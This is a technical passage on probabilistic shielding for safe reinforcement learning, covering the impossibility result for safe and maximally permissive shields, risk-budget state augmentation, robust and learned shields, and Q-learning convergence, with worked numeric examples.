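Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if the executed policy always stays within the risk limit, and maximally permissive if the shield leaves every safe policy unchanged. A classical shield has both properties when the limit is 0. But they prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield has both, even if it remembers all past risks.

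For a limit of 0.5, the five states are a start, two rooms, a goal and a failure state. From the start, chance sends the agent to either room with equal probability. Each room has a safe action that leads to the goal and a risky action that is certain to lead to failure. Consider three policies:

- Policy A takes the risky action in room 1 and the safe action in room 2. It fails with a probability of 0.5.
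- Policy B does the reverse and also fails with a probability of 0.5.
- Policy C takes the risky action in both rooms and always fails.

A and B are safe, so a maximally permissive shield must leave them unchanged. It must therefore permit the risky action in room 1, where A takes it, and in room 2, where B takes it. But an agent following C behaves exactly like A up to the point where it enters room 1, and exactly like B up to the point where it enters room 2. The shield cannot intervene in either room, so it permits C.

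For another limit v, we can change the start so that it leads to each room with a small probability x, directly to failure with probability v − x, and otherwise to the goal. The total risk is then exactly v with one risky room and v + x with two.

A risk limit applies to everything a policy might do, but a shield observes only what happens in one run. This difference doesn't matter when the limit is 0, because a single risky choice in a reachable state makes the whole policy unsafe. A program that could inspect the entire policy in advance would also avoid the problem, but shields are meant to work with any agent, and a Q-learner's policy keeps changing during training.

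The theorem doesn't directly imply a loss of return, because V_shield equals V_safe whenever the shield permits a best safe policy. But engineers normally compute a shield without using the rewards. Suppose a safe shield lets the agent take the risky action with a probability of at most p₁ in room 1 and p₂ in room 2. An agent that uses both permissions fully fails with probability (p₁ + p₂) / 2. Because the shield is safe, this is at most 0.5, so the limit in at least one room is 0.5 or less. If the only reward is 10 for the risky action in that room, the best safe policy earns 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, and the best permitted policy earns at most 2.25. For every safe shield in this MDP, there are therefore rewards for which over-blocking reduces the return by at least half of V_safe.

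### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues then ask which weaker guarantees a shield can give. Their shields receive the probability of each of the agent's possible actions, not only the action it picks.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in all the situations that did not occur. It adds up the extra risk of each choice so far:

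incurred risk = sum over all choices so far of P × [risk after the choice − risk(s)]

P is the probability of reaching that decision, given the agent's earlier choices. The shield permits a choice if the sum is at most v minus the lowest achievable risk at the start.

In the example with two decisions and a limit of 0.2, this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A risky first action uses 0.09 of it. The agent then reaches the second decision with probability 0.9, where another risky action would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. The total of 0.171 would exceed the allowance, so the optimistic shield blocks the action. After a careful first action, a risky second one adds only 0.09, so the shield permits it. The shield is correct in both cases.

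The optimistic shield does not keep total risk within the limit in the two-room example. The allowance is 0.5, and the risky action in either room uses exactly 0.5, because the agent reaches each room only half the time. The shield therefore permits the action in both rooms, and policy C, which takes it in both, always fails. In general, the optimistic shield leaves every safe policy unchanged but guarantees only weak safety, which means that some safe policy would have made the same choices in the observed run.

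The pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It records how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst possible ones, and permits a risky action only once this margin is large enough. It is always safe, but its guarantee on permissiveness is weak because it may change a choice whenever the choices observed so far are compatible with some unsafe policy. With two decisions, it permits a careful action followed by a risky one but not the reverse, although both orders have a total risk of 0.19. With two rooms, it permits no risk.

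A saturated shield lies between these two. It is safe, and no other safe shield permits all the same policies and at least one more. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits the risky action only in room 1 and another only in room 2. Others divide the risk, for example by permitting the action with probability up to 0.3 in one room and 0.7 in the other. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, so the definition does not determine which one to use. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but they have no general algorithm for computing one directly.

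The offline method starts with a classical shield and adds permissions one at a time, using a log of an agent's behaviour. For each recorded choice, it calculates the failure probability of the riskiest policy that the shield would allow if it also permitted that choice. If this probability is within the limit, the method adds the permission. The order matters because useless permissions added early can use up the allowed risk that a valuable one would need later.

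An online version does the same with the agent's latest run, but it can add permissions only after the run ends. If it added them immediately, the agent would get the permission for whichever room it entered, room 1 or room 2. Each permission would pass the test when the shield added it, but the agent would fail in either room.

### What the shields permitted in experiments

Heck and colleagues compared eight shields in four simulated environments. These were the corridor with the pit, two drone deliveries on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells, and a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. They used three agents, one trained only for reward ("greedy"), one trained to prefer safe choices and one that acted at random. They tried three risk limits in each environment. For each combination, they determined the probability of failure and the share of the agent's choices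 that the shield permitted over the first 50 steps.

The table gives some of their results for the greedy agent. Each cell shows the probability of failure with the shield, followed by the share of permitted choices.

| Environment | Risk without a shield | Limit | Classical | Additive delta-shield | Offline | Offline without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0 / 2.0% | 0 / 2.0% | 0.100 / 20.2% | 0 / 2.0% |
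| Battery | 0.479 | 0.05 | 0 / 77.1% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.050 / 84.8% | 0.044 / 84.4% |
| Smaller drone grid | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0 / 20.7% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.200 / 65.6% | 0.054 / 23.9% |
| Larger drone grid | 0.912 | 0.2 | 0 / 16.0% | 0.139 / 91.5% | 0.200 / 74.3% | 0 / 16.0% |

The additive delta-shield often either had no effect or acted the same as a classical shield. On the larger drone grid it did much better, staying within the limit while permitting more than the offline shield. But this result holds only for the agent tested, and another agent could combine the permitted risks into a higher total. The offline shield must stay within the limit for every agent.

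The pessimistic shield permitted almost the same choices as the classical one in every environment. On the larger drone grid, the optimistic shield permitted 96.7% of the greedy agent's choices, and the agent failed with probability 0.586, nearly three times the limit. The online shield came close to the offline one, permitting 20.4% of choices in the corridor at a limit of 0.1.

Memory made a large difference in three of the four rows. A permission without memory applies every time the agent returns to a state, so the shield has to account for the agent taking the same risk repeatedly. With memory, however, each permission covers only one history, and the log contains only some of the possible histories. In the battery environment with a limit of 0.2, the version without memory permitted slightly more (92.4% against 90.8%).

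These percentages measure permissiveness, not return. The agents did not learn under the shields, so the experiment does not show how well a Q-learner would use the additional choices.

### The best return within a risk limit

In the vehicle example, we can calculate exactly what a risk limit is worth. Suppose the agent takes the short road with probability q and then chooses fast with probability f and slow otherwise. Its return and its probability of crashing are

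return = 7.5 × (1 − q) + q × (7.2 + 0.9 × f) = 7.5 − 0.3 × q + 0.9 × q × f

risk = 0.1 × q × f

For a given risk, q × f is fixed, and the return is highest when q is as small as possible. The agent should therefore always go fast when it takes the short road, and take that road with probability q = 10v. Substituting this gives, for limits up to 0.1,

V_safe = 7.5 + 6v

When v is 0.05, the best safe policy chooses the long road or the short road with equal probability in s0, and earns 7.8.

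| Policy | Return | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, then slow | 7.2 | 0 |
| Long | 7.5 | 0 |
| Short, then fast or slow with equal probability | 7.65 | 0.05 |
| Long, or short then fast, with equal probability | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| Short, then fast | 8.1 | 0.1 |

A shield with a threshold on single actions can either block the fast action or permit it. If it blocks the fast action, V_shield is 7.5. The rule lowers the value by 8.1 − 7.8 = 0.3, and over-blocking lowers it by another 0.3. If the shield permits the fast action, Q-learning finds the policy worth 8.1, which crashes twice as often as the rule allows. V_shield is then higher than V_safe, but only because the shield permits an unsafe policy.

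The vehicle can take a risk in only one place, so the optimistic shield's assumption about all other situations is always correct, and the impossibility theorem does not cause the problem here. The shield permits fast with probability f exactly when 0.1 × q × f is at most v, so it is both safe and maximally permissive, and its V_shield is 7.8. But what it permits in s1 depends on q, the probability that the agent took the short road, and a fixed list of permitted actions for s1 cannot vary with q.

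### Why the best policy may need a coin toss

In an ordinary MDP, the greedy policy for the true action values is optimal, so randomising gains nothing. This stops being true when a second quantity, such as risk, has a limit.

We can see why by counting how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner. A limit on another weighted sum of these frequencies cuts through the polytope and creates new corners along its edges, where the agent mixes two deterministic policies. In the vehicle example, the new corner lies on the edge between "long" and "short, then fast".

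Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for this theory. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on it, shows that the best deterministic policy within a limit can be worse than the best randomised one by as much as the gap between the best and worst policies. But *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in only one state, between two actions, as it does in s0.

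*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that involves no danger. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a hub between them. From the hub it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. If it chooses between its two options with equal probability everywhere, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal. A deterministic policy without memory always goes from the hub to the same region, so it never returns to the other one.

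### What this means for Q-learning

Q-learning's greedy policy is deterministic except in how it breaks ties. In the vehicle example with v at 0.05, no greedy policy within the limit earns more than 7.5, even under the optimistic shield. The missing 0.3 then counts as a learning shortfall, although every entry in the Q-table may have converged to its correct value.

A penalty for crashing does not solve the problem. If a crash costs x, the short road followed by fast is worth 8.1 − 0.09 × x, and the long road is still worth 7.5. If x is below about 6.67, the greedy agent always takes the short road and crashes with probability 0.1. If x is above that value, the agent always takes the long road. At that value the two roads are tied and every mixture of them is optimal for the penalised reward, but the table does not indicate that the agent should mix them equally. Random exploration does not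 help either, because its probabilities do not depend on the risk limit.

A more basic problem is that the best action in a state can depend on where the run started. If the vehicle starts in s0, the best policy for a limit of 0.05 always goes fast in s1, because the coin toss in s0 has halved the risk. If the vehicle starts in s1, it can go fast only half the time. Q-learning stores one value for each state and action, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

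Many algorithms for constrained problems adjust the penalty during learning, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the risk is below the limit. In the vehicle example, such an algorithm would keep switching between the two roads. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that such methods need not converge to an optimal policy, so stopping and keeping the latest policy can give a bad result. But they also prove that if the adjustment never stops, the long-run averages satisfy the limits and the average reward comes close to the optimum. They therefore include the current penalty in the state and keep updating it after training. Other methods, including those of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), add a variable to the state that tracks the risk or the constraint.

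Engineers may also have good reasons to reject randomized policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random decisions are hard to explain and to account for, and *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But under a limit on an expected cost, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, whereas finding the best randomized one takes polynomial time. The 2024 paper shows how to approximate the best deterministic policy efficiently.

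*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires the limit to hold from every point of a run onwards, not only from the start. Each option in a random choice must then be acceptable by itself, so the agent can take the best one and doesn't need randomness. With v at 0.05, this stricter rule forbids fast in s1, so V_safe falls to 7.5 and a shield that blocks fast no longer over-blocks. A threshold on single actions would still fail in the example with two decisions, where either risky action alone keeps the total at 0.19 but both together raise it to 0.271.

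## Risk budgets as a way to the best policy within a limit

In the vehicle example, whether the agent may go fast in s1 depends on how likely it was to take the short road in s0, and a fixed list of permitted actions for s1 can't reflect that. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, handles this by adding a risk budget to the state. The budget is the highest probability of failure the agent may still incur from that state on. The agent itself must divide the budget among the possible next states before it knows which one it will reach.

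### Choosing an action and the next budgets

Each state of the new MDP is a pair (s, b) of an original state and a budget between 0 and 1. A run starts with b equal to the risk limit v. At each step, the agent chooses a probability for each original action and a budget b(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield permits the choice if it meets two conditions:

- The expected next budget is at most b. This expectation covers both the agent's random choice of action and the environment's random response.
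- Every next state gets a budget of at least β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest risk the agent can achieve from there.

If the environment moves to s′, the new state is (s′, b(s′)). The rewards stay the same. A failure state needs a budget of 1, because failure has already happened.

With a limit of 0.05, the vehicle starts in (s0, 0.05). Suppose the agent assigns a budget of 0 to the end of the long road and 0.1 to s1, and takes each road with probability 0.5. The expected next budget is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the shield permits this. In s1, going fast leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a safe end, which needs no budget. The expected next budget is 0.1, which equals the agent's current budget, so it may always go fast. Its expected return is 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 7.8, the best possible within this limit.

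Other budgets for s1 give lower returns:

| Budget for s1 | Highest permitted probability of the short road | Highest permitted probability of fast in s1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.65 |
| 0.08 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 7.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 7.65 |

With a risk budget below 0.1, the agent sometimes takes the short road and then goes slow, which is worse than taking the long road. Any budget above 0.1 goes unused, because going fast uses only 0.1.

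The coin toss in s0 is a single action in the new MDP. For given next budgets, the permitted mixtures of original actions form a polytope, and only its corners are actions in the new MDP. Each corner is either one original action or a mixture of two that uses up the budget. With budgets of 0 and 0.1, the corners are "long" and "long or short with equal probability". An agent that always picks the action with the highest value can therefore randomise, which the greedy policy of ordinary Q-learning can't do deliberately.

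The budget also solves the problem that the best action in s1 depends on where the run started. The states (s1, 0.1) and (s1, 0.05) have values 9 and 8.5. The agent always goes fast in the first state and does so only half the time in the second.

### A bound on the lowest achievable risk

Let risk(s) again be the lowest achievable probability of failure from s. The bound β(s) must be at least risk(s) in every state, and preferably close to it. Every non-failure state s must also have an action for which the expected value of β in the next state is at most β(s). This second requirement prevents dead ends, because the agent can always take that action, give each next state s′ the budget β(s′), and have a permitted choice there too.

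The usual way to compute risk(s) is value iteration. It starts with 1 for failure states and 0 for all others, and repeatedly replaces each value with the lowest expected next-state value that any action gives. The values approach the true risks from below, so stopping early can leave them too low. If the true lowest risk in some state is 0.02 but the estimate is still 0, the agent may enter that state with a budget of 0, which no action can meet. *Probabilistic Shielding* therefore uses interval iteration, a variant that also provides an upper bound.

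This calculation requires the probabilities of safety-relevant transitions but not the rewards. In a test based on Pacman, it left out the coins the agent could collect and still covered more than 100,000 states.

### Why the limit holds and the best policy survives

By the safety theorem, every memoryless policy in the new MDP fails with probability at most v. The proof uses induction on n to show that the probability of failing within n steps from (s, b) is at most b. For n = 0, either the agent has already failed and b is 1, or the probability is 0. For n + 1 steps, the probability equals the expected probability of failing within n steps from the next state, which is at most the expected next budget, and that is at most b. Taking n to infinity extends the bound to the whole run. The same reasoning works if the policy changes during the run, as a Q-learner's policy does during training.

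The optimality theorem has three parts. The new MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory beyond the budget. If β is exact, this policy achieves a return of V_safe. Otherwise, the best return under the shield approaches V_safe as β approaches the true risks, provided some policy has a risk strictly below v (Slater's condition).

An exact β does not reduce the best return achievable within the limit. For any policy that stays within the limit, the agent can declare a budget for each next state equal to the probability that the policy fails from there. The expected value of these budgets is the policy's current probability of failure, so the shield permits the choice. Every safe policy therefore has a counterpart in the new MDP with the same return, and V_shield equals V_safe.

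With a limit of 0, the construction is almost the same as the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues.

### What a loose bound costs

If β is too high, the agent must reserve budget for risks that don't exist. Suppose β is 0.01 instead of 0 wherever a run ends without a crash. The long road then uses 0.01 of the budget, and going fast in s1 uses 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. With a budget of 0.05, the agent can take the short road and then go fast with probability (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.109 − 0.01), or about 0.404. Over-blocking therefore lowers its return by 0.058, from 7.8 to 7.742.

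Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on this loss. If rewards lie between −Z and Z and the largest error in β is e, then

loss ≤ 2Z / (1 − gamma) × e / (e + v − β(s0))

The first factor is the largest possible difference between two returns. We can derive the second by mixing two policies. The shield would allow the best safe policy if every budget were larger by e, so that policy needs a starting budget of v + e. A cautious policy that follows β needs only β(s0). If the agent follows the cautious policy with probability w and the best safe policy otherwise, the expected budget equals v when w is the fraction in the formula.

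In the example, w is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The mixture earns 0.8 × 7.8 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 7.74, almost exactly what the agent can achieve. The theorem's bound is much weaker because it must also cover cautious policies that earn far less than the best one. With rewards of up to 10, the bound allows a loss of 40, about five times the entire return. The fraction w also shows why Slater's condition is needed. If the limit leaves no margin above the lowest achievable risk, even a tiny error in β can rule out every useful policy.

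### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

With an exact β, this shield is safe and lets the agent follow every safe policy. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that use only what has happened so far and the agent's current choice of action. The budget method also requires the agent to declare how much risk it may take in situations that might never occur.

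In the example with two equally likely rooms and a limit of 0.5, the agent must now assign budgets to both rooms before it enters one. Policy A, which takes the risk only in room 1, assigns 1 and 0, while policy B assigns 0 and 1. Both have an expected budget of 0.5, so the shield permits them. Policy C, which takes the risk in both rooms, would need a budget of 1 in each. Its expected budget would be 1, so the shield blocks it at the start. An agent that arrives in room 1 with a budget of 1 must therefore have given up the risky action in room 2.

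A saturated shield divides the risk between the rooms in advance, whereas the budget method lets the agent learn which division earns the most. If the only reward is 10 for the risky action in room 1, the agent can declare budgets of 1 and 0 and earn the full 4.5.

Heck and colleagues don't discuss this reconciliation, but they list the method among ways of "training policies that account for their own safety budget" and not among shields that work with any policy. The method can't protect a finished policy that specifies no budgets unless someone first works out how likely that policy is to fail from each state.

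### What a Q-table would need

Because budgets are real numbers, the new MDP has infinitely many states and actions, so the convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning doesn't apply directly. One solution is to allow only a finite list of budgets. If every state still has a permitted choice, the result is an ordinary finite MDP, and Q-learning with the maximum over permitted choices converges to its best policy. The safety proof still works because each remaining choice meets the same conditions.

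A short list of risk budgets can reduce the return. If the vehicle can only use budgets of 0, 0.05 and 1, the best return is 7.65. Adding 0.1 to the list raises it to 7.8.

The bigger problem is the size of the Q-table. One of the grid worlds in *Probabilistic Shielding* has 81 cells and four moves. The robot sometimes slips in another direction, so a move can end in up to four places. An ordinary Q-table needs 81 × 4 = 324 entries. With 11 budget levels, there are 81 × 11 = 891 states, and each move has up to 11⁴ = 14,641 ways to assign budgets to the next cells. The table then needs up to about 52 million entries for the four moves, not counting mixtures of moves.

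The experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead, which trains a neural network to choose actions directly. In four grid worlds where the highest possible return was 1, the shielded agent reached 1 or nearly 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, but much more slowly in two worlds where the agent had to get past lava, because it had to find a safer route than the straight path open to the unshielded agent.

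The optimality theorem shows that the new MDP contains a policy with value V_safe, so over-blocking is no longer a problem. However, PPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy, so there may still be a learning shortfall.

### Transition probabilities learned from samples

The 2025 method assumes that the transition probabilities are known. In the robust version, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them from samples. They count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and compute an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. These intervals define a robust MDP, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the intervals. The shield permits a choice only if the expected next budget stays within the current one under the worst probabilities the adversary could pick. The bound β also assumes the worst case.

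They prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy that follows it stays within the limit whatever the adversary does. The agent also always has a permitted way to continue. If β is exact, the shield is also optimal, but only compared with policies that are safe in the worst case. The safety guarantee also holds in the real environment if all the intervals contain the true probabilities. If each of ψ intervals is wrong with probability at most τ, they are all correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

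In the vehicle example, suppose engineers know that only the fast action can cause a crash, but not how often it does. The table shows the case where one test in ten ends in a crash. It uses the same type of interval as the paper, at 95% confidence, and the risk limit is again 0.05.

| Tests of fast | Highest crash probability in the interval | Permitted probability of short, then fast | Return | True risk |
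|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.445 | 0.11 | 7.57 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.176 | 0.28 | 7.67 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.42 | 7.75 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.106 | 0.47 | 7.78 | 0.047 |

With few samples, the shield greatly overestimates the danger of the fast action, and the agent uses only part of the risk the rule allows. More samples recover most of the lost return.

The problem is harder if engineers don't know which actions can cause a crash, because no number of harmless trips proves that a crash is impossible. After 50 harmless trips on the long road, the upper end of the interval for its crash probability is still 0.071. If engineers know no more about the other actions, no policy is certain to meet the limit of 0.05, and no shield exists. It takes 72 harmless trips to bring the upper end below 0.05.

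Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore also consider the case where every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum were 0.04, 100 harmless trips would rule out a crash with the same confidence.

### How far the robust shield can fall short

Their near-optimality theorem compares the best return under the learned shield with V_safe in the real environment. For discounted returns, it states that

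loss ≤ 2Z / (1 − gamma) × [ A + gamma^T + (T × η + D) / (κ + T × η + D) ]

for whichever number of steps T makes the bracket smallest. The symbols measure different sources of loss:

- A is the fraction from the earlier bound, with β compared with the exact lowest risk in the robust MDP. It is 0 if β is exact.
- η is the largest difference between the true transition probabilities of any action and those the adversary could pick.
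- D is the largest difference between the lowest achievable risk in the robust MDP and in the real one.
- κ is the margin by which some policy stays below the limit even in the worst case.

The proof takes the best safe policy for the real environment and replaces it with a cautious policy after T steps. The switch affects only rewards after step T, which is where the factor gamma^T comes from. In the robust MDP, the combined policy may exceed the limit by up to T × η + D. To correct this, the agent uses the cautious policy from the start with a probability equal to the last fraction. A later switch preserves more of the reward but leaves more time for errors in the probabilities to add up.

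Suppose gamma is 0.9, A is 0, κ is 0.04, η is 0.001 and D is 0.01. The best T is about 25, and the bracket is 0.54, so the agent could lose over half the range of possible returns. Making η and D ten times smaller would reduce the bracket to about 0.13, but it would take about 100 times as many samples, because the width of an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Even with 20,000 samples, a 95% interval around a probability of 0.1 extends about 0.004 to each side. The theorem proves that the loss eventually disappears, but it guarantees little for realistic amounts of data.

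It also requires that, if the shield works on a simplified state, the history of simplified states and actions determines the full history. Pacman's coins meet this condition, because the path Pacman has taken determines which coins are left. The condition fails when the shield ignores a video buffer that fills and empties at random. The agent might want to take more risk when the buffer is empty, but it can only assign budgets to states that the shield distinguishes. One of the test environments has such a buffer, so only the safety guarantee applies there.

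### Experiments with different sample sizes

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the robust shield in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and set the overall confidence to 0.95. They compared it with the 2025 shield, both with the true probabilities and with simple estimates from the samples.

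With too few samples, the robust shield sometimes did not exist, for example in a version of Pacman where moves could go wrong. Where it existed, it met the safety requirement by a comfortable margin, but the rewards were low. As the number of samples grew, the rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities. The shield based on simple estimates often earned high rewards, especially in Pacman, but frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples.

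Each safety evaluation used only 15 episodes. In ordinary Pacman the limit was 0.05, which allows less than one failure in 15 episodes on average, so the evidence that the robust shield is safe comes mainly from the theorem.

The experiments also left out part of what makes the method optimal, because the agent chose the mixture of actions but not the budgets. A simple program set the budgets by adding the same margin to β for every next state. In the vehicle example, this program would give s1 a budget of 0.05 no matter how the agent mixed the two roads, and the best return would be 7.65 instead of 7.8. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut is conservative. They again trained the agents with PPO.

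### A learned estimate of the lowest cost

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses neither a model nor a simulator. Its rule is that the expected discounted cost of a run must not exceed d. If a crash has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, this limits the probability of a crash, except that later crashes count for less.

A learned function called the cost critic replaces β. It estimates the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. The agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action, and no budget may be below the critic's estimate. If the proposal would exceed the current budget on average, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget. For example, if the vehicle is in s1 with a budget of 0.05 and always proposes fast, the shield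 executes fast half the time and a harmless action otherwise.

ProSh limits the average cost over runs, so a few runs can exceed the limit. Keeping a running total of costs and stopping the agent when it reaches the limit would instead restrict every run. With a limit of 0.05, that rule would forbid fast, because a crash has a cost of 1.

The agent attaches budgets to actions and not to next states, so it can't decide how to divide the risk when one action has several possible outcomes. The method carries any budget above the estimated minimum over to all next states equally. In the two-room example, each room would get 0.5. If only the risky action in room 1 earned a reward, the agent could take it half the time and would earn 2.25 instead of 4.5. The optimality proof therefore covers only deterministic environments, where each action has one outcome. For random environments, Hamel-De le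 Court and colleagues suggest learning which next states should get more of the budget. The vehicle would not have this problem, because each road leads to a single next state and the agent itself makes the random choice between them.

Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *ProSh*, a shorter conference version, give the bounds in their clearest form. Let Δ be the critic's largest error, x₀ the starting budget and gamma_c the discount factor for costs. If x₀ is at least the critic's estimate of the lowest cost from the start, every shielded policy satisfies

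expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − gamma_c)

In a deterministic environment, there is also a shielded policy whose return is at least as high as that of the best policy with a cost of at most d. The shielded policy's cost may be as high as d + 4Δ / (1 − gamma_c), so this guarantee applies only if the agent is allowed to exceed the limit slightly.

With gamma_c at 0.99 and a critic error of 0.01, these two excesses are 2 and 4. They may be tolerable if the limit is 10, as in several of their tests, but a bound of 2.05 does not limit a crash probability that should stay below 0.05. Engineers could compensate for the critic error by starting with a smaller budget, but only if they know how large the error is. It is likely to be large early in training.

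Q-learning can train the critic on costs, with a minimum in place of the maximum. If the critic is stored in a table, its error goes to zero as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. That includes high-cost actions, which the shield permits only with a limited probability, and not at all once the budget is down to the estimated minimum cost.

The researchers used TD3, a deep learning method for continuous actions, in six control tasks with four simulated robots. Costs stayed below the limit throughout training in two running tasks and, after a few steps, in two tasks where the robot had to circle an area. In the two tasks where the robot had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal, the average cost was mostly below the limit, but part of the spread between runs was above it.

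The shield changes with the critic throughout training, so the agent that learns from rewards isn't learning in a fixed MDP. The bounds guarantee a good policy but don't show that the agent converges to it. Proving convergence would take a separate argument, such as the one in *RECREG* for safety tests whose errors vanish.

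## Whether Q-learning converges when the shield changes during training

The usual convergence proof assumes that the permitted actions in each state never change. It therefore covers a shield that engineers learn from samples and then freeze, but not one that they keep updating while the agent learns.

### Leftover values and missing data

The Bellman operator takes a maximum over permitted actions. When the shield changes which actions are permitted, the operator changes, and so does the table that Q-learning is approaching. Suppose that in the vehicle example the shield at first blocks both slow and fast in s1 because there is too little data on either. Only retreat remains, so the short road is worth 1.8. Once the shield unblocks slow, the same road is worth 7.2. Both versions of the operator are contractions, but they have different fixed points. If the shield switches between them forever,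 Q-learning has no single table to converge to.

Even one change can cause a long delay, because the table still contains values from the old shield. Suppose the reward for the long road is 7, so that short and slow is the best permitted plan after the change. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each entry is the average of all its past targets. If the agent took the short road 1,000 times before the change, the entry for short is about 1.8. The average passes 7 only after another 26,000 trips with a target of 7.2. Until then, the agent takes the short road only when it explores. If it explores in 5% of runs and picks either road with equal probability, 26,000 trips take about a million runs.

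A constant step size of 0.1 would need only 32 trips, but it breaks the theorem's step-size condition and leaves permanent noise in random environments.

The shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the shield. With the confidence intervals from the section on risk budgets, it took 72 harmless trips to show that a crash probability was below 0.05. If the shield blocks an action until this evidence exists, the agent can never collect the evidence itself. Q-learning may still converge, but only to the best policy under an incorrect shield.

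### When the changes stop

The simplest sufficient condition for convergence is that the shield changes only finitely many times and the agent keeps trying every action that the final shield permits, in every state it can reach. The convergence theorem holds for any starting table, so we can treat the table at the last change as the starting table. The remaining step sizes still have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The table therefore converges to the true values of the restricted MDP under the final shield, even if we don't know when the last change happens.

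Sometimes the operator only approaches its final form in the limit. Let e be the largest difference in any entry between the results of applying the current and final operators to the current table. If the table is at distance d from the final values, applying the current operator brings it to within gamma × d + e of them. The distance goes to zero if e does, but it may remain as large as c / (1 − gamma) if e never falls below some level c.

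For lists of permitted actions, however, e can't shrink gradually. Wrongly blocking the action slow lowers the value of s1 from 8 to 2, however small the error in the risk estimate that caused it. The lists must therefore become exactly right after some finite time wherever a mistake affects the values. Convergent risk estimates ensure this unless an action's true risk is exactly at the threshold. The estimate for such an action can keep crossing the threshold, so the shield would keep blocking and unblocking it.

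### A backup policy that learns separately

Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* contains a convergence result for Q-learning under a shield that is also learned. The method trains two policies on states that include the memory of the safety automaton. The task policy maximises return, and the backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. The backup policy's penalty for a violation is the same however late it happens, because discounting starts only after the violation.

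At step t, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy acts from then on. If the estimate is below a step limit v_t, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The step limits must add up to no more than the total risk limit v. In a run of T steps, each limit can be v / T. In an endless run, each limit can be 6v / (π² × (t + 1)²), and the limits then add up to v.

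An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimates the risk of continuing with the task policy and its corrections, so the permitted actions depend on the task policy, which in turn depends on the permitted actions. In *RECREG*, by contrast, the true risk of an action depends only on the environment and the backup policy. The lists of permitted actions can therefore settle before the task policy does, provided the agent collects enough data.

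The safety theorem's conditions do not quite guarantee its conclusion that the total risk stays within v. They require the backup policy's own risk from the start to be below v and the step limits to add up to at most v. Suppose v is 0.05 and a run has two steps, each with a limit of 0.025. The first step causes a crash with probability 0.04 whatever the agent does. The second offers a harmless action and one with a risk of 0.024. The backup policy's total risk is 0.04, so both conditions hold. But the shield leaves the first step to the backup policy and then permits the risky action, for a total risk of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.024, or about 0.063.

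A correct bound is the backup policy's risk from the initial state plus the sum of the step limits v_t. The expected remaining risk stays the same while the backup policy acts, and each permitted action can raise it by at most v_t. The theorem therefore holds as stated if the backup policy has no risk from the initial state. Otherwise, engineers have to reserve part of v for that risk.

### The safety-aware update

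The task policy's table uses this operator:

(BQ)(s, a) = expected value of [ r + gamma × max over all b of Q(s′, b) ] if the shield permits a in s, and 0 if it does not

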